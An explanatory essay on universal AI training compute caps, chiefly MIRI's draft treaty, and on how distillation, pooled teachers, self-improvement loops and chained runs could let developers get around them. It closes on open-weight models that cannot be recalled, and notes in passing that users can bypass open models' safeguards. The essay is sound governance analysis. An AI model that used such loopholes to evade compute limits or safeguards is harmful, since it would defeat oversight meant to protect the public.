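# Where above-cap teacher models could come from under a universal training compute cap

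## What does a training compute cap limit, and how does distillation work?

A training compute cap forbids training an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations. Proponents want to prevent, or at least delay, AI systems far more capable than humans, and they use the amount of computation as a proxy for the capability that training produces. A universal cap is meant to apply to every developer in every country.

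Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student is usually smaller, and it acquires part of the teacher's ability with much less compute than the teacher's training took. If a teacher above the training compute cap exists somewhere, a developer can train a student that complies with the cap on the teacher's outputs and obtain abilities the cap was meant to prevent. The teacher could be a model whose training ended before the cap took effect, or it could come from a data center licensed to exceed the cap, a state outside the agreement, or a secret training run.

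### Training, running and counting operations

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which use very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn an input into an output. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every token that might come next. To train it, a developer feeds it text, compares its predictions with the tokens that followed, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make those tokens more probable. Doing this over trillions of tokens takes huge clusters of chips. During inference, which means running a finished model, the parameters stay fixed and the chips only compute one next token after another.

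Training and running a model both consist mostly of multiplications and additions, each of which counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Running a model takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter per token, so the usual estimate for generating text is 2 × parameters × tokens. Training needs the same forward calculation plus a backward one, which works out how to change each parameter and takes about twice as many operations, so the estimate for training is 6 × parameters × tokens. Some models use only part of their network for any given token, and for those the estimate counts just the active parameters. The two formulas ignore some of the work, especially on very long texts, but they are accurate enough for thresholds that are a factor of ten or more apart.

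A training compute cap limits the number of operations used to train a model, as a proxy for what the model can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed current proposal, says that limiting capability directly would be preferable, but concedes that nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before it is trained. Computation also has practical advantages as a target for regulation. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) likens large amounts of it to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Software crosses borders at no cost, whereas AI chips come from a supply chain in which one firm (ASML) builds the machines that etch them and another (TSMC) manufactures the vast majority. *Taking control* (2023), which recommends that the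 United States and the United Kingdom start with national caps, argues that governments can monitor advanced AI development because only a few data centers are powerful enough for it.

Training compute becomes a worse proxy for capability as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would produce a model that takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. A fixed cap would therefore allow more capable models each year, so Scher and colleagues propose both lowering the cap and slowing research into better training methods.

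### The thresholds in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues work in the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, has three thresholds for training:

- Above 10^22 FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance, hand over code and data for inspection, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Only techniques on an approved list may go into it.
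- Above 10^23 FLOP, post-training is illegal. Post-training means any further training after a model's first large run, and the draft extends the term to all training of models that predate the agreement. The separate limit exists because many such models are already in the public's hands.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, all training is illegal, apart from exceptions that the treaty's technical body may grant.

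A developer who trains a model with less than 10^22 FLOP needs no permission and files no report. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in mid-2025, so the ban would start a little below the frontier at that time. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a short version of the draft, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, the first of which was GPT-4.

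A limit on operations would be hard to enforce if anyone could run a large cluster unobserved, so the draft also limits hardware. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared and monitored facility. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip, which performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

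The number 16 follows from the training thresholds. Scher and colleagues assume that the operator uses 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's speed, and runs the chips at 50 percent of their maximum. Sixteen H100s then need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The team openly accepts that someone with undeclared chips could reach the monitoring threshold in a week, but reaching the prohibited scale would be impractical.

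The proposed rules would still allow anyone to run existing models. Declared facilities could keep serving existing chatbots while inspectors checked that the chips were not training anything new. One proposed check is to connect the chips with slow cables, which would limit a site to inference because training needs much faster connections. Scher and colleagues chose this permissive approach partly because controls on inference would be more invasive, and partly because they did not think the models of August 2025 were capable enough to need such controls. This choice matters for distillation because a teacher model that writes answers for a student is doing inference.

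### Other proposals, and the law as it stands

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also draws the line at 10^24 FLOP, with regulation starting at 10^21. His ban is wider than MIRI's because it covers deploying, transferring, possessing and using systems above the line as well as developing them. The parties would review the thresholds at least once a year. Aguirre's example figure for training is a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP, but he would also bar any AI system from performing inference faster than 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100s. The higher training cap changes the distillation problem, because a developer could legally train a model with hundreds of times more compute than DeepSeek-V3 used, and the permitted models would themselves be formidable teachers.

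No such cap is in force anywhere. A 2023 US executive order only required developers to report models above 10^26 FLOP, and the government has since rescinded it, as Aguirre notes. In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". A former negotiator of binding US security agreements writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that nothing in the accord legally compels the companies to change their behavior.

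The large developers that now ask for limits have mostly asked for something other than compute caps. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law letting regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. He prefers this to caps on computing power but gives no values for the thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. On the same day, OpenAI proposed that the industry measure its limits partly by perplexity, a score for how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Neither proposal has become a rule.

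### How a developer distills a model

Suppose a developer has a small language model, the student, that is mediocre at mathematics, and has access to a much better one. The developer first collects prompts, perhaps several hundred thousand problems that cover the abilities the student should acquire, and may use a model to write variations on them.

Next, the teacher answers every prompt, often several times. It often writes out its reasoning too, which lets the student learn the intermediate steps as well as the result.

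The developer then filters the teacher's answers. If a problem has a known solution, the developer discards answers that don't match it. For programming tasks, the developer can run the code automatically to check whether it passes its tests. The developer also removes duplicates, rambling answers and answers with broken formatting. The remaining answers can be better than the teacher's average, because a teacher that solves a hard problem once in four attempts still produces one correct solution to keep.

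Finally the student trains on what is left, in the same way that it trained on ordinary text. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training lowers the sum

−Σ log p_student(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

over all positions t in the answer. In words, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote, given the same prompt and the same text so far.

There is a richer version, in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of its finished text. At each position the training then lowers

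−Σ p_teacher(v) log p_student(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If a teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 90 percent as the capital of Australia and "Sydney" 6 percent, a student that trains on text sees only the word "Canberra". A student that trains on probabilities also learns which wrong answer is the tempting one, and how tempting. Each token carries more information, so the student can get by with fewer of them.

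The two versions require different kinds of access to the teacher. Training on text requires only the text, which anyone with access to an online service can get by sending prompts and saving the replies. Training on full probabilities normally requires the teacher's weights, or the cooperation of whoever holds them. A commercial service may return the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, but its operator can withdraw that feature. Developers who have the weights on their own machines can also train the student to imitate the teacher's internal calculations, or have the teacher grade the student's own writing token by token, which corrects the mistakes that student tends to make. Matching probabilities is simplest when both models split text into the same tokens, whereas training on text works between any two models.

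### What one run costs

For example, a developer might first train a student with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text. A teacher with 100 billion active parameters would then generate 10 billion tokens of answers, and the developer would train the student on those. The times below use the draft's rate for 16 H100s, which is 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days.

| Step | Estimate | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s | Position under MIRI's draft |
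|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training of the student | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | about 17 months | Legal, but needs approval and monitoring |
| Teacher writes the answers | 2 × 100 billion × 10 billion | 2 × 10^21 | about 35 hours | Inference, so no training threshold applies |
| Student trains on the answers | 6 × 8 billion × 10 billion | 4.8 × 10^20 | about 8 hours | Below the monitoring line |

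The 35-hour estimate is optimistic, because chips seldom reach half their maximum speed when generating text, and the teacher must also process the prompts. The basic result does not depend on these details. Even if the developer discarded three of every four answers, generating the required 40 billion tokens would take 8 × 10^21 FLOP, still below 10^22. The student could train on about 200 billion teacher tokens, twenty times the number in the example, before its run reached the monitoring threshold. With the original 10 billion tokens, a student of up to about 165 billion parameters would stay below that threshold.

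An inspector would see only the student's initial training, which would look like an ordinary legal training run because the distillation that follows adds less than 0.1% to the student's total training compute. A developer could also skip this initial training by downloading an existing model of similar size.

A regulator would have little to notice, because eight hours on 16 H100s is under six days on a single one, though this arithmetic does not settle how much of the teacher's ability the student retains. To monitor this run, the authorities would have to lower the threshold about twentyfold, to a level that one small cluster can pass in a working day, and they would have to know where all the small clusters are. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below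 100. They already describe the 16-chip limit as challenging to enforce.

Another possibility is to count training compute differently. Aguirre would add the teacher's training compute to the student's total, which would put this student over the cap whenever its teacher was over it, although a regulator would first have to identify the teacher model.

The teacher is therefore a more promising target for enforcement than the student's training run, because teachers take far more computation to create and there are far fewer of them. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to a slowdown in one country. They argue that if American companies held back, Chinese companies would slow down too because they would have less capable models to distill from.

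## Does distillation break a cap only when some teacher exceeds it?

Anyone who wants to enforce a cap by controlling teachers must assume that a permitted model cannot be a dangerous teacher. One argument for this assumption starts by defining the ceiling as the best ability that anyone can reach by training within the cap.

1. A student can gain from a teacher abilities that it could not reach by other permitted training.
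2. If developers trained every teacher within the cap, the teachers' abilities were already reachable, so copying them lifts no one above the ceiling.
3. Therefore distillation breaches the cap only if someone trained a teacher above it.

The conclusion follows from premise 2 alone. Premise 1 explains why an above-cap teacher would matter. If students could get everything a teacher offers by other legal means, distillation would be harmless however strong the teacher was. Comparing the same student with and without a strong teacher tests premise 1. Premise 2 fails if permitted models alone can produce something better than permitted training was supposed to allow.

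### Breaking the letter and breaking the purpose

A developer can break the letter of a cap by using more counted operations on a run than the rule allows, or break its purpose by obtaining abilities above the ceiling, whatever the count. Someone who wastes 2 × 10^24 FLOP on a badly designed run breaks the letter of MIRI's draft but may end up with a mediocre model. In distillation, the student's run is small enough to stay within any plausible limit, so the argument above has to be about purpose.

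The two come apart because the usual count leaves out most of what goes into a distilled model. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the full cost as a sum, which comes to the following with the estimates from the previous section:

6NₛDₛ + 2NₜDₛ + 6NₜDₜ

Here Nₛ and Nₜ are the numbers of parameters in the student and the teacher, Dₛ is the number of tokens the student learns from, and Dₜ is the number of tokens in the teacher's own training. The three terms are the compute for training the student, calculating the teacher's probabilities, and originally training the teacher. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, wrote in a post with Google DeepMind staff that policies typically count only the student's training.

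The post also lists other ways to raise a model's ability that a simple count misses. Developers generate synthetic training text, train separate reward models to grade a model's answers, and connect the finished model to tools such as web search. For phi-4, a small Microsoft model, generating synthetic text took about a quarter of the budget for the main training run. The EU's AI Act counts synthetic text generation, but the rescinded US executive order did not.

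Some transfer involves no training. Kim, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Agent Memory Distillation*, gave four small student models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, a store of knowledge drawn from the work of a larger model, GPT-5-mini. The students received guidance on the whole task and its parts at the start, and guidance on individual software functions whenever they called one incorrectly. Their average accuracy rose by 27.2 percentage points on AppWorld, 11.2 on BFCL V3 and 3.4 on ToolSandbox, all tests of tool use. The students' parameters never changed, so the transfer counts as zero operations under a training cap.

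### How much ability passes to the student

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the best-known distillation experiment on reasoning. R1 is a 671-billion-parameter model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. It would count as an above-cap teacher because DeepSeek built it on DeepSeek-V3, which exceeds the limit in MIRI's draft. DeepSeek generated 800,000 training samples with R1 and trained six smaller open-weight models on them, with no further steps.

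As a control, DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without a teacher. It used reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, rewarding the model for answers that a program verified as correct. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved in one attempt on AIME (a mathematics competition for American school students), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

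| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
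| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

R1 solved 79.8 percent of the AIME problems. The 32-billion-parameter student scored about 7 points lower than R1, but 26 points higher than the same base model trained by reinforcement learning alone. Even the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the same size as the legal student in the earlier cost example, solved half the problems. Newer systems have beaten all these scores, but the comparison between training with and without a teacher is still good evidence for premise 1.

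Some abilities transferred much less well. The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on competition mathematics, but only about half as high on programming and 16 points lower on science. For the 32-billion-parameter model, learning from the teacher added 26 points in mathematics but only 7 on the science questions. A plausible explanation is that the samples taught the students how to work through a problem, but a small model still lacks much of the knowledge that other problems require.

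In DeepSeek's tests, small models trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher did not match the distilled students. The first attempts, on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, produced no meaningful improvement on AIME because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. In another experiment, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained this way reached 22.3 percent, compared with 7.9 percent for the standard version of that model. The distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen reached 55.5 percent, though it started from a different base model.

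Busbridge and colleagues studied the question more systematically, but with a narrower measure. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, and had the students match the teachers' full probabilities. They measured loss, the average of −log p for the token that actually came next in unseen text, where lower is better. They could predict a student's loss to within about 1 percent from its number of parameters, the number of tokens it learned from, and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size and training data mattered only through their effect on the teacher's loss.

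With a modest number of tokens, students learned more from a teacher than from the same amount of ordinary text. With enough tokens or compute, ordinary training always caught up. This would weaken premise 1 only if a developer could reach that point without exceeding the cap. The point rises with the size of the student, so a small model may reach it legally while a larger one runs into the cap first.

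Recent work has moved from answering questions to agents, models that carry out a task over many steps by running commands and reading the results. These students train on trajectories, which are complete records of a teacher's commands and their results. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) turned real questions from the programming site Stack Overflow into tasks that a program could check automatically, then trained two Qwen3 models on about 15,300 trajectories by DeepSeek-V3.2, a 685-billion-parameter teacher. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, the 8-billion-parameter student rose from 2.5 to 11.8 percent and the 32-billion-parameter student from 3.4 to 24.3 percent. Both remained below the teacher's 39.6 percent.

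The larger student therefore reached about three fifths of its teacher's score, and the smaller one less than a third. More data of the same kind may not close the gap. Another project, Nemotron-Terminal, trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on 490,500 trajectories, 32 times as many, and reached 27.4 percent.

Recorded trajectories are part of the difficulty. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) explains that they cover only the situations the teacher met. A weaker student makes mistakes the teacher would not have made, and then has no example to follow. The remedy is to let the student act and have the teacher advise on the situations the student gets into, so the teacher must stay available during training.

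Better use of the recordings also helps. *AgentTune* (2026) trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to answer legal questions, using the trajectories of a 9-billion-parameter teacher. It left the retrieved documents out of the training target, so that the students learned to search rather than recite the documents. On a test of contract review, the 0.5-billion-parameter student scored 45.8 percent, 4.8 points more than without this change. The gain was on one narrow task and the teacher was small, so the result shows little about how far general ability would carry over.

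### The capacity gap

A stronger teacher does not always produce a stronger student. When Busbridge and colleagues held the student fixed and improved the teacher, the student's loss first fell and eventually rose again, an effect called the capacity gap. As the teacher improves, its probabilities become harder for the student to reproduce, and the two models' predictions grow further apart. Busbridge and colleagues attribute this to a difference in learning capacity, which depends on how well each model has learned as well as on its size. The best teacher for a larger student is therefore stronger than the best teacher for a smaller one.

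Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, studied how a strong teacher can mislead a student. They had a Qwen3 student with 1.7 billion parameters write 16 answers to each question and measured how probable larger Qwen3 models considered each answer. These probabilities matter when a teacher grades the student's own answers. On one set of mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter teacher gave a wrong answer a higher probability than a correct one for 36.3 percent of the questions, and a teacher four times as large did so for 34.7 percent. On SuperGPQA, a test of specialist knowledge, the larger teacher did so more often than the smaller one, for 65.6 percent of questions against 59.7 percent. Students trained on bad guidance became overconfident and lost the ability to correct their own mistakes.

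The agent experiments contain a more striking case, with a different cause. Yang and colleagues compared four teachers on 8,100 tasks that all four had solved. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest Terminal-Bench score of the four, at 69.4 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest, at 39.3 percent. Yet the 32-billion-parameter student scored 15.5 percent after learning from Opus and 20.6 percent after learning from DeepSeek. Opus tended to go straight to the solution, taking 3.8 turns on average, while DeepSeek took 7.3 and inspected files before and after changing them. Students needed to learn those checks. When the researchers removed them from the training target, the score of DeepSeek's student fell to 13.8 percent.

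But Yang and colleagues fixed the problem with Opus just by telling it in the prompt to inspect the relevant files before changing anything. The 32-billion-parameter student trained on the new trajectories reached 19.5 percent, almost level with DeepSeek's student.

The capacity gap itself has other workarounds. A developer can pick a weaker teacher, use a larger student, or insert a "teacher assistant", a model of intermediate size that learns from the strong teacher and then teaches the small student. Hara and Hino (2026) mention this last method as a known remedy in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*. The capacity gap limits how much a small student can learn from a very strong teacher, but premise 1 still holds. A regulator shouldn't rely on the gap for protection, or assume that the most capable teacher will do the most damage.

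### Can permitted models climb above the ceiling together?

Premise 2 is the weaker one. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, effectively deny it. They describe a developer whose model A is below a regulatory threshold. The developer could train a more capable model B and cross the threshold, or use A to teach a successor that matches B and stays below it. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators assume this second route reduces the compute needed by up to about tenfold.

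Most of the evidence behind that figure shows only that a student can come close to its teacher with a fraction of the resources. TinyBERT, for example, is 7.5 times smaller than BERT, the language model that taught it. A copy of A made this way would still be only as good as A, and the loophole as described requires the student to surpass its teacher. The evidence for that is thinner.

Busbridge and colleagues appear to have found the opposite. Once they counted the compute used to train the teacher, the best distilled student always had a higher loss than a model of the same size trained directly with the same total compute. They say this is expected, since distillation would otherwise beat training on the data itself.

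That does not support premise 2, however, because a cap limits the compute of each run, not the total across runs. A teacher at 10^24 FLOP and a student at 10^24 FLOP together use 2 × 10^24, and a single direct run of that size would exceed the cap. The finding is compatible with a student that does worse than that larger run but better than any direct run within the cap. Four methods could exploit the difference between per-run and total compute.

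**Pooled teachers.** Suppose a developer trains ten specialists, each at the cap, and uses them all to teach one student. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a 2018 experiment by Schmitt and colleagues in which several expert agents, each trained on a different task, taught a single new agent. The new agent matched one trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps, and its final performance was 42.2 percent higher. These were reinforcement learning agents rather than language models, and the comparison was with an agent that had no teachers, so the figure doesn't show that the student beat the specialists at their own tasks. A developer could also put ten specialists behind one interface without distilling anything, but pooling combines their skills in one model, which matters for problems that need several at once. If the ceiling means the best result of a single run, pooling can break premise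 2. But this takes eleven permitted runs, ten for the specialists and one for the student, so the ceiling has to be defined over all permitted compute.

A reasoning model solves harder problems when it can write more before it answers. The developer can keep the correct solutions, train the model to reach them more quickly, and start again from the improved model. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines this loop, which the philosopher Toby Ord had identified as a threat to compute thresholds. The essay came out of a MIRI fellowship but gives only its author's view.

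Longer thinking alone can make up for a substantial amount of training compute. To match the score of a 10^25 FLOP model on GPQA Diamond, a 10^24 FLOP model had to write 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, roughly 14 times as many. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that, in general, each tenfold saving in training compute requires about 25 times as much inference. Thinking time can't replace training without limit, because performance eventually levels off and models with more training compute score higher at any given number of tokens.

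R1-Zero, R1's predecessor, is the clearest demonstration of the training half of the loop. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning on its own checked answers, with no teacher, and its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Epoch AI estimates that this took about a fifth as much compute as the base model's original training. That would be around 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times MIRI's limit for post-training, but smaller runs of the same kind would be legal.

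It is unknown whether a developer can repeat the loop many times. DeepSeek tried a related method, in which the model searches systematically through possible solutions and learns from what it finds, and reported that improving a model over repeated rounds remained a significant challenge. Ruiloba Portilla found only circumstantial evidence that companies run such a loop. The main evidence is that developers favor small models that are cheap to run and that the cost of running one standard set of tests has fallen about 73-fold a year.

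Of the four methods, this one most weakens premise 2 as stated, because it lets a permitted model improve without an outside teacher. The ceiling therefore depends on how much inference is permitted as well as how much training, and MIRI's draft doesn't limit inference.

**Students that outperform their teachers.** In some of Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, the student ended up with a lower loss than its teacher. This is less surprising given that their study included students larger than their teachers. Hara and Hino's theoretical work helps to explain when it can happen. They analyze a simplified setting with a true rule, a teacher that lacks one of the factors in the rule, and a student that imitates the teacher. The imitation error is ½E[(t − s)²] and the true error is ½E[(t₀ − s)²], where t₀, t and s are the outputs of the true rule, the teacher and the student, and E is the average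 over inputs. As the missing factor becomes more important, the true error rises but the imitation error stays the same. The student lacks the same factor as the teacher, and further imitation can't supply it.

Hara and Hino cite earlier studies which found that a student can outperform a teacher whose errors are random, because random errors partly cancel out over many examples. Filtering the teacher's answers has a similar effect. A student can thus be more reliable than its teacher, but it needs another source, such as a program that checks answers, to learn something the teacher never knew. These findings refute the reason given in premise 2, that copying can't take a student past its teacher, but they leave the conclusion standing. The better student came from a permitted run that learned from a permitted teacher, so its ability was already reachable within the rules.

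**Chained runs.** The simplest way around a cap on single runs is to split a large run into smaller ones. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer who trains a model to just below a threshold and then continues training it in a second run that is also below the threshold. They estimate that 14.4 percent more compute is enough to lower loss by 2 percent, a detectable improvement, and recommend counting further training once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute. A related method, model expansion, enlarges a trained network and then trains it further, which by their figures saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute. If savings of that size held at the cap, a run at the limit would match an ordinary run with 1.25 to about 4 times the compute.

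A rule that adds up all the training of one model would cover both methods, and MIRI's limit on post-training partly does this. Neither would cover a chain in which each finished model teaches a new one. It is unknown how much such a chain could improve its models. In Busbridge and colleagues' formula, a student with unlimited parameters and data only matches its teacher's loss, so a chain of pure imitation would bring no improvement. Each step would have to add something new, such as answers that the previous model found by reasoning longer and that a program verified. Chaining is another reason the ceiling must cover all permitted compute.

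### The argument in its defensible form

The ceiling should therefore be the best ability that anyone can reach with everything the rules permit: any number of permitted runs, in any order or combination, together with all permitted inference. The argument then becomes:

1. From a teacher with abilities above the ceiling, a student within the cap can acquire some of those abilities. How many depends on the student's size, the kind of task and the way the teacher works.
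2. Permitted models that teach one another, or themselves, cannot exceed the ceiling, because the ceiling already includes whatever they can achieve in this way.
3. Therefore distillation lifts someone above the ceiling only if a teacher's abilities exceed it, and such a teacher must have had more training compute than the cap allows.

In this form the argument holds, but Premise 2 is now true by definition, and the uncertainty is about how high the ceiling is. Someone who sets the cap at 10^24 FLOP because a single run of that size looks safe underestimates what the rule permits. No one has measured by how much, because no published experiment combines pooling, long thinking and chained runs at that scale. The sensible response is to set the cap with a safety margin and restrict repeated training of permitted models, whether or not an above-cap teacher exists.

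Distillation from an above-cap teacher also doesn't always break the cap, because the teacher may be no more capable than the best model that permitted training can produce. If training methods improve threefold each year, as estimated in a source that Scher and colleagues cite, then after about two years a permitted run can match a teacher trained with ten times the cap. From then on, distilling from that teacher adds little that permitted training couldn't provide. MIRI's draft proposes lowering the cap over time and slowing research into training methods. Both measures would limit how capable permitted models can become, but they would also lengthen the period in which an old above-cap model is worth distilling.

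## What can be done about open-weight models released before the cap?

Anyone can already download several above-cap models, so a developer who wants one as a teacher doesn't have to train it. A developer who has the weights can use every form of distillation without a company monitoring the requests. These models would stay in circulation no matter when the cap took effect.

### How many models are already above the line

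Scher and colleagues estimated in mid-2025 that there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates of about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26 as of April 2025. These totals include closed models that the public can use only through a service. The numbers have grown quickly. Epoch AI found only two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2020, whereas developers released more than 40 in 2023.

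Any figure for the end of 2026 is an extrapolation. Kumar and Manning assume that the compute used for AI grows about fourfold a year and that developers keep dividing it between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 (90 percent interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). Steady exponential growth from the April 2025 counts to those medians would give about 65 models above 10^25 and about 11 above 10^26 at the end of 2026. If the number above 10^24 grew at the same rate as the number above 10^25, it has doubled since MIRI's count, to between 100 and 200.

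That last range, 100 to 200, could be too high, because in the forecast the count above a lower threshold grows proportionally more slowly. It could also be too low, because the database behind the forecast lists only notable models, and Kumar and Manning warn that it misses more of them the further they are from the frontier. Many developers also keep their training compute secret. To find models above 10^25 with undisclosed compute, Epoch AI looks for benchmark scores that match those of the weakest models known to exceed that level.

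Only some of these models have open weights. The table shows a selection from Epoch AI's May 2026 data, with three closed models for comparison. The last column is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Release | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | Open | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 |
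| Qwen3-235B, updated version | July 2025 | Open | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | Open | 4.4 × 10^24 | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Open | No estimate | 151.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
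| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |

All the open models with a training compute estimate are between four and six times above MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, except Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. More compute did not always produce a better model. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 20 points higher than GPT-4, although its training took a fifth of the compute.

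Chinese companies made every open model in the table except OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and they have since released stronger ones. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at cyber tasks in October 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is also near the top. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat the earlier GLM-5.2 in joint tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes, but was far behind the leading American models at attacking software.

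### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually express the lag as the number of months since a closed model first matched the best open one. On the ECI, Epoch AI measured an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. The later gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) found a similar lag on another index, where GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, while the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

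The lag is longer for cyber tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the two models performed like closed models released four to seven months before them, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its own cyber index. The two organizations use different tests, so Epoch's figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again, but it is a reason not to expect the gap to close soon.

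Benchmarks may also overstate how capable open models are. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho warns that distilled models in particular may do well on the tests their developers targeted and worse elsewhere. Even so, open models lag only a short time behind closed ones. Had a cap taken effect in October 2026, the best open-weight teacher would have been about as capable as the best closed models of that spring or early summer. Cutting off access to every closed model would have denied distillers only those few months of progress.

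### Why nobody can withdraw them

An open-weight model is a file. DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 671 gigabytes if each parameter occupies a byte, so it fits on an ordinary hard drive. It runs without contacting its developer, who cannot turn it off. Changing the license would affect only users who comply with it. To recall the model, a government would have to find every copy in every country, because distribution could restart from a single missed copy. The developer also cannot supervise what the model does. The Decoder notes in its account of AISI's tests that users can easily bypass the safeguards of open models because no one controls access.

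Even deleting the teacher wouldn't be enough, because its saved answers can still be used to train students. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens suffice to distill DeepSeek-R1. At around four characters per token, that is about 16 gigabytes of text, which fits on a cheap memory card. Researchers often publish the outputs they have trained on so that others can repeat their experiments. Anyone who keeps such a dataset can train new students on it indefinitely, including students much larger or better designed than any that existed when the teacher generated the answers.

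A stored dataset is a worse teacher than a working model, since it usually lacks the teacher's probabilities and can't respond to a student's mistakes. Deleting the teacher would therefore have some effect, but no one can delete a model whose weights are already public.

### MIRI's answer: permit use and limit retraining

Scher and colleagues accept that no one can stop people from using models whose weights are public, but they think preventing large modifications is feasible. The draft's 10^23 FLOP limit on further training of these models is meant to do that. Without the limit, a developer could download a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, use another 10^24 to train it further, and get a model better than either the old one or a new legal one.

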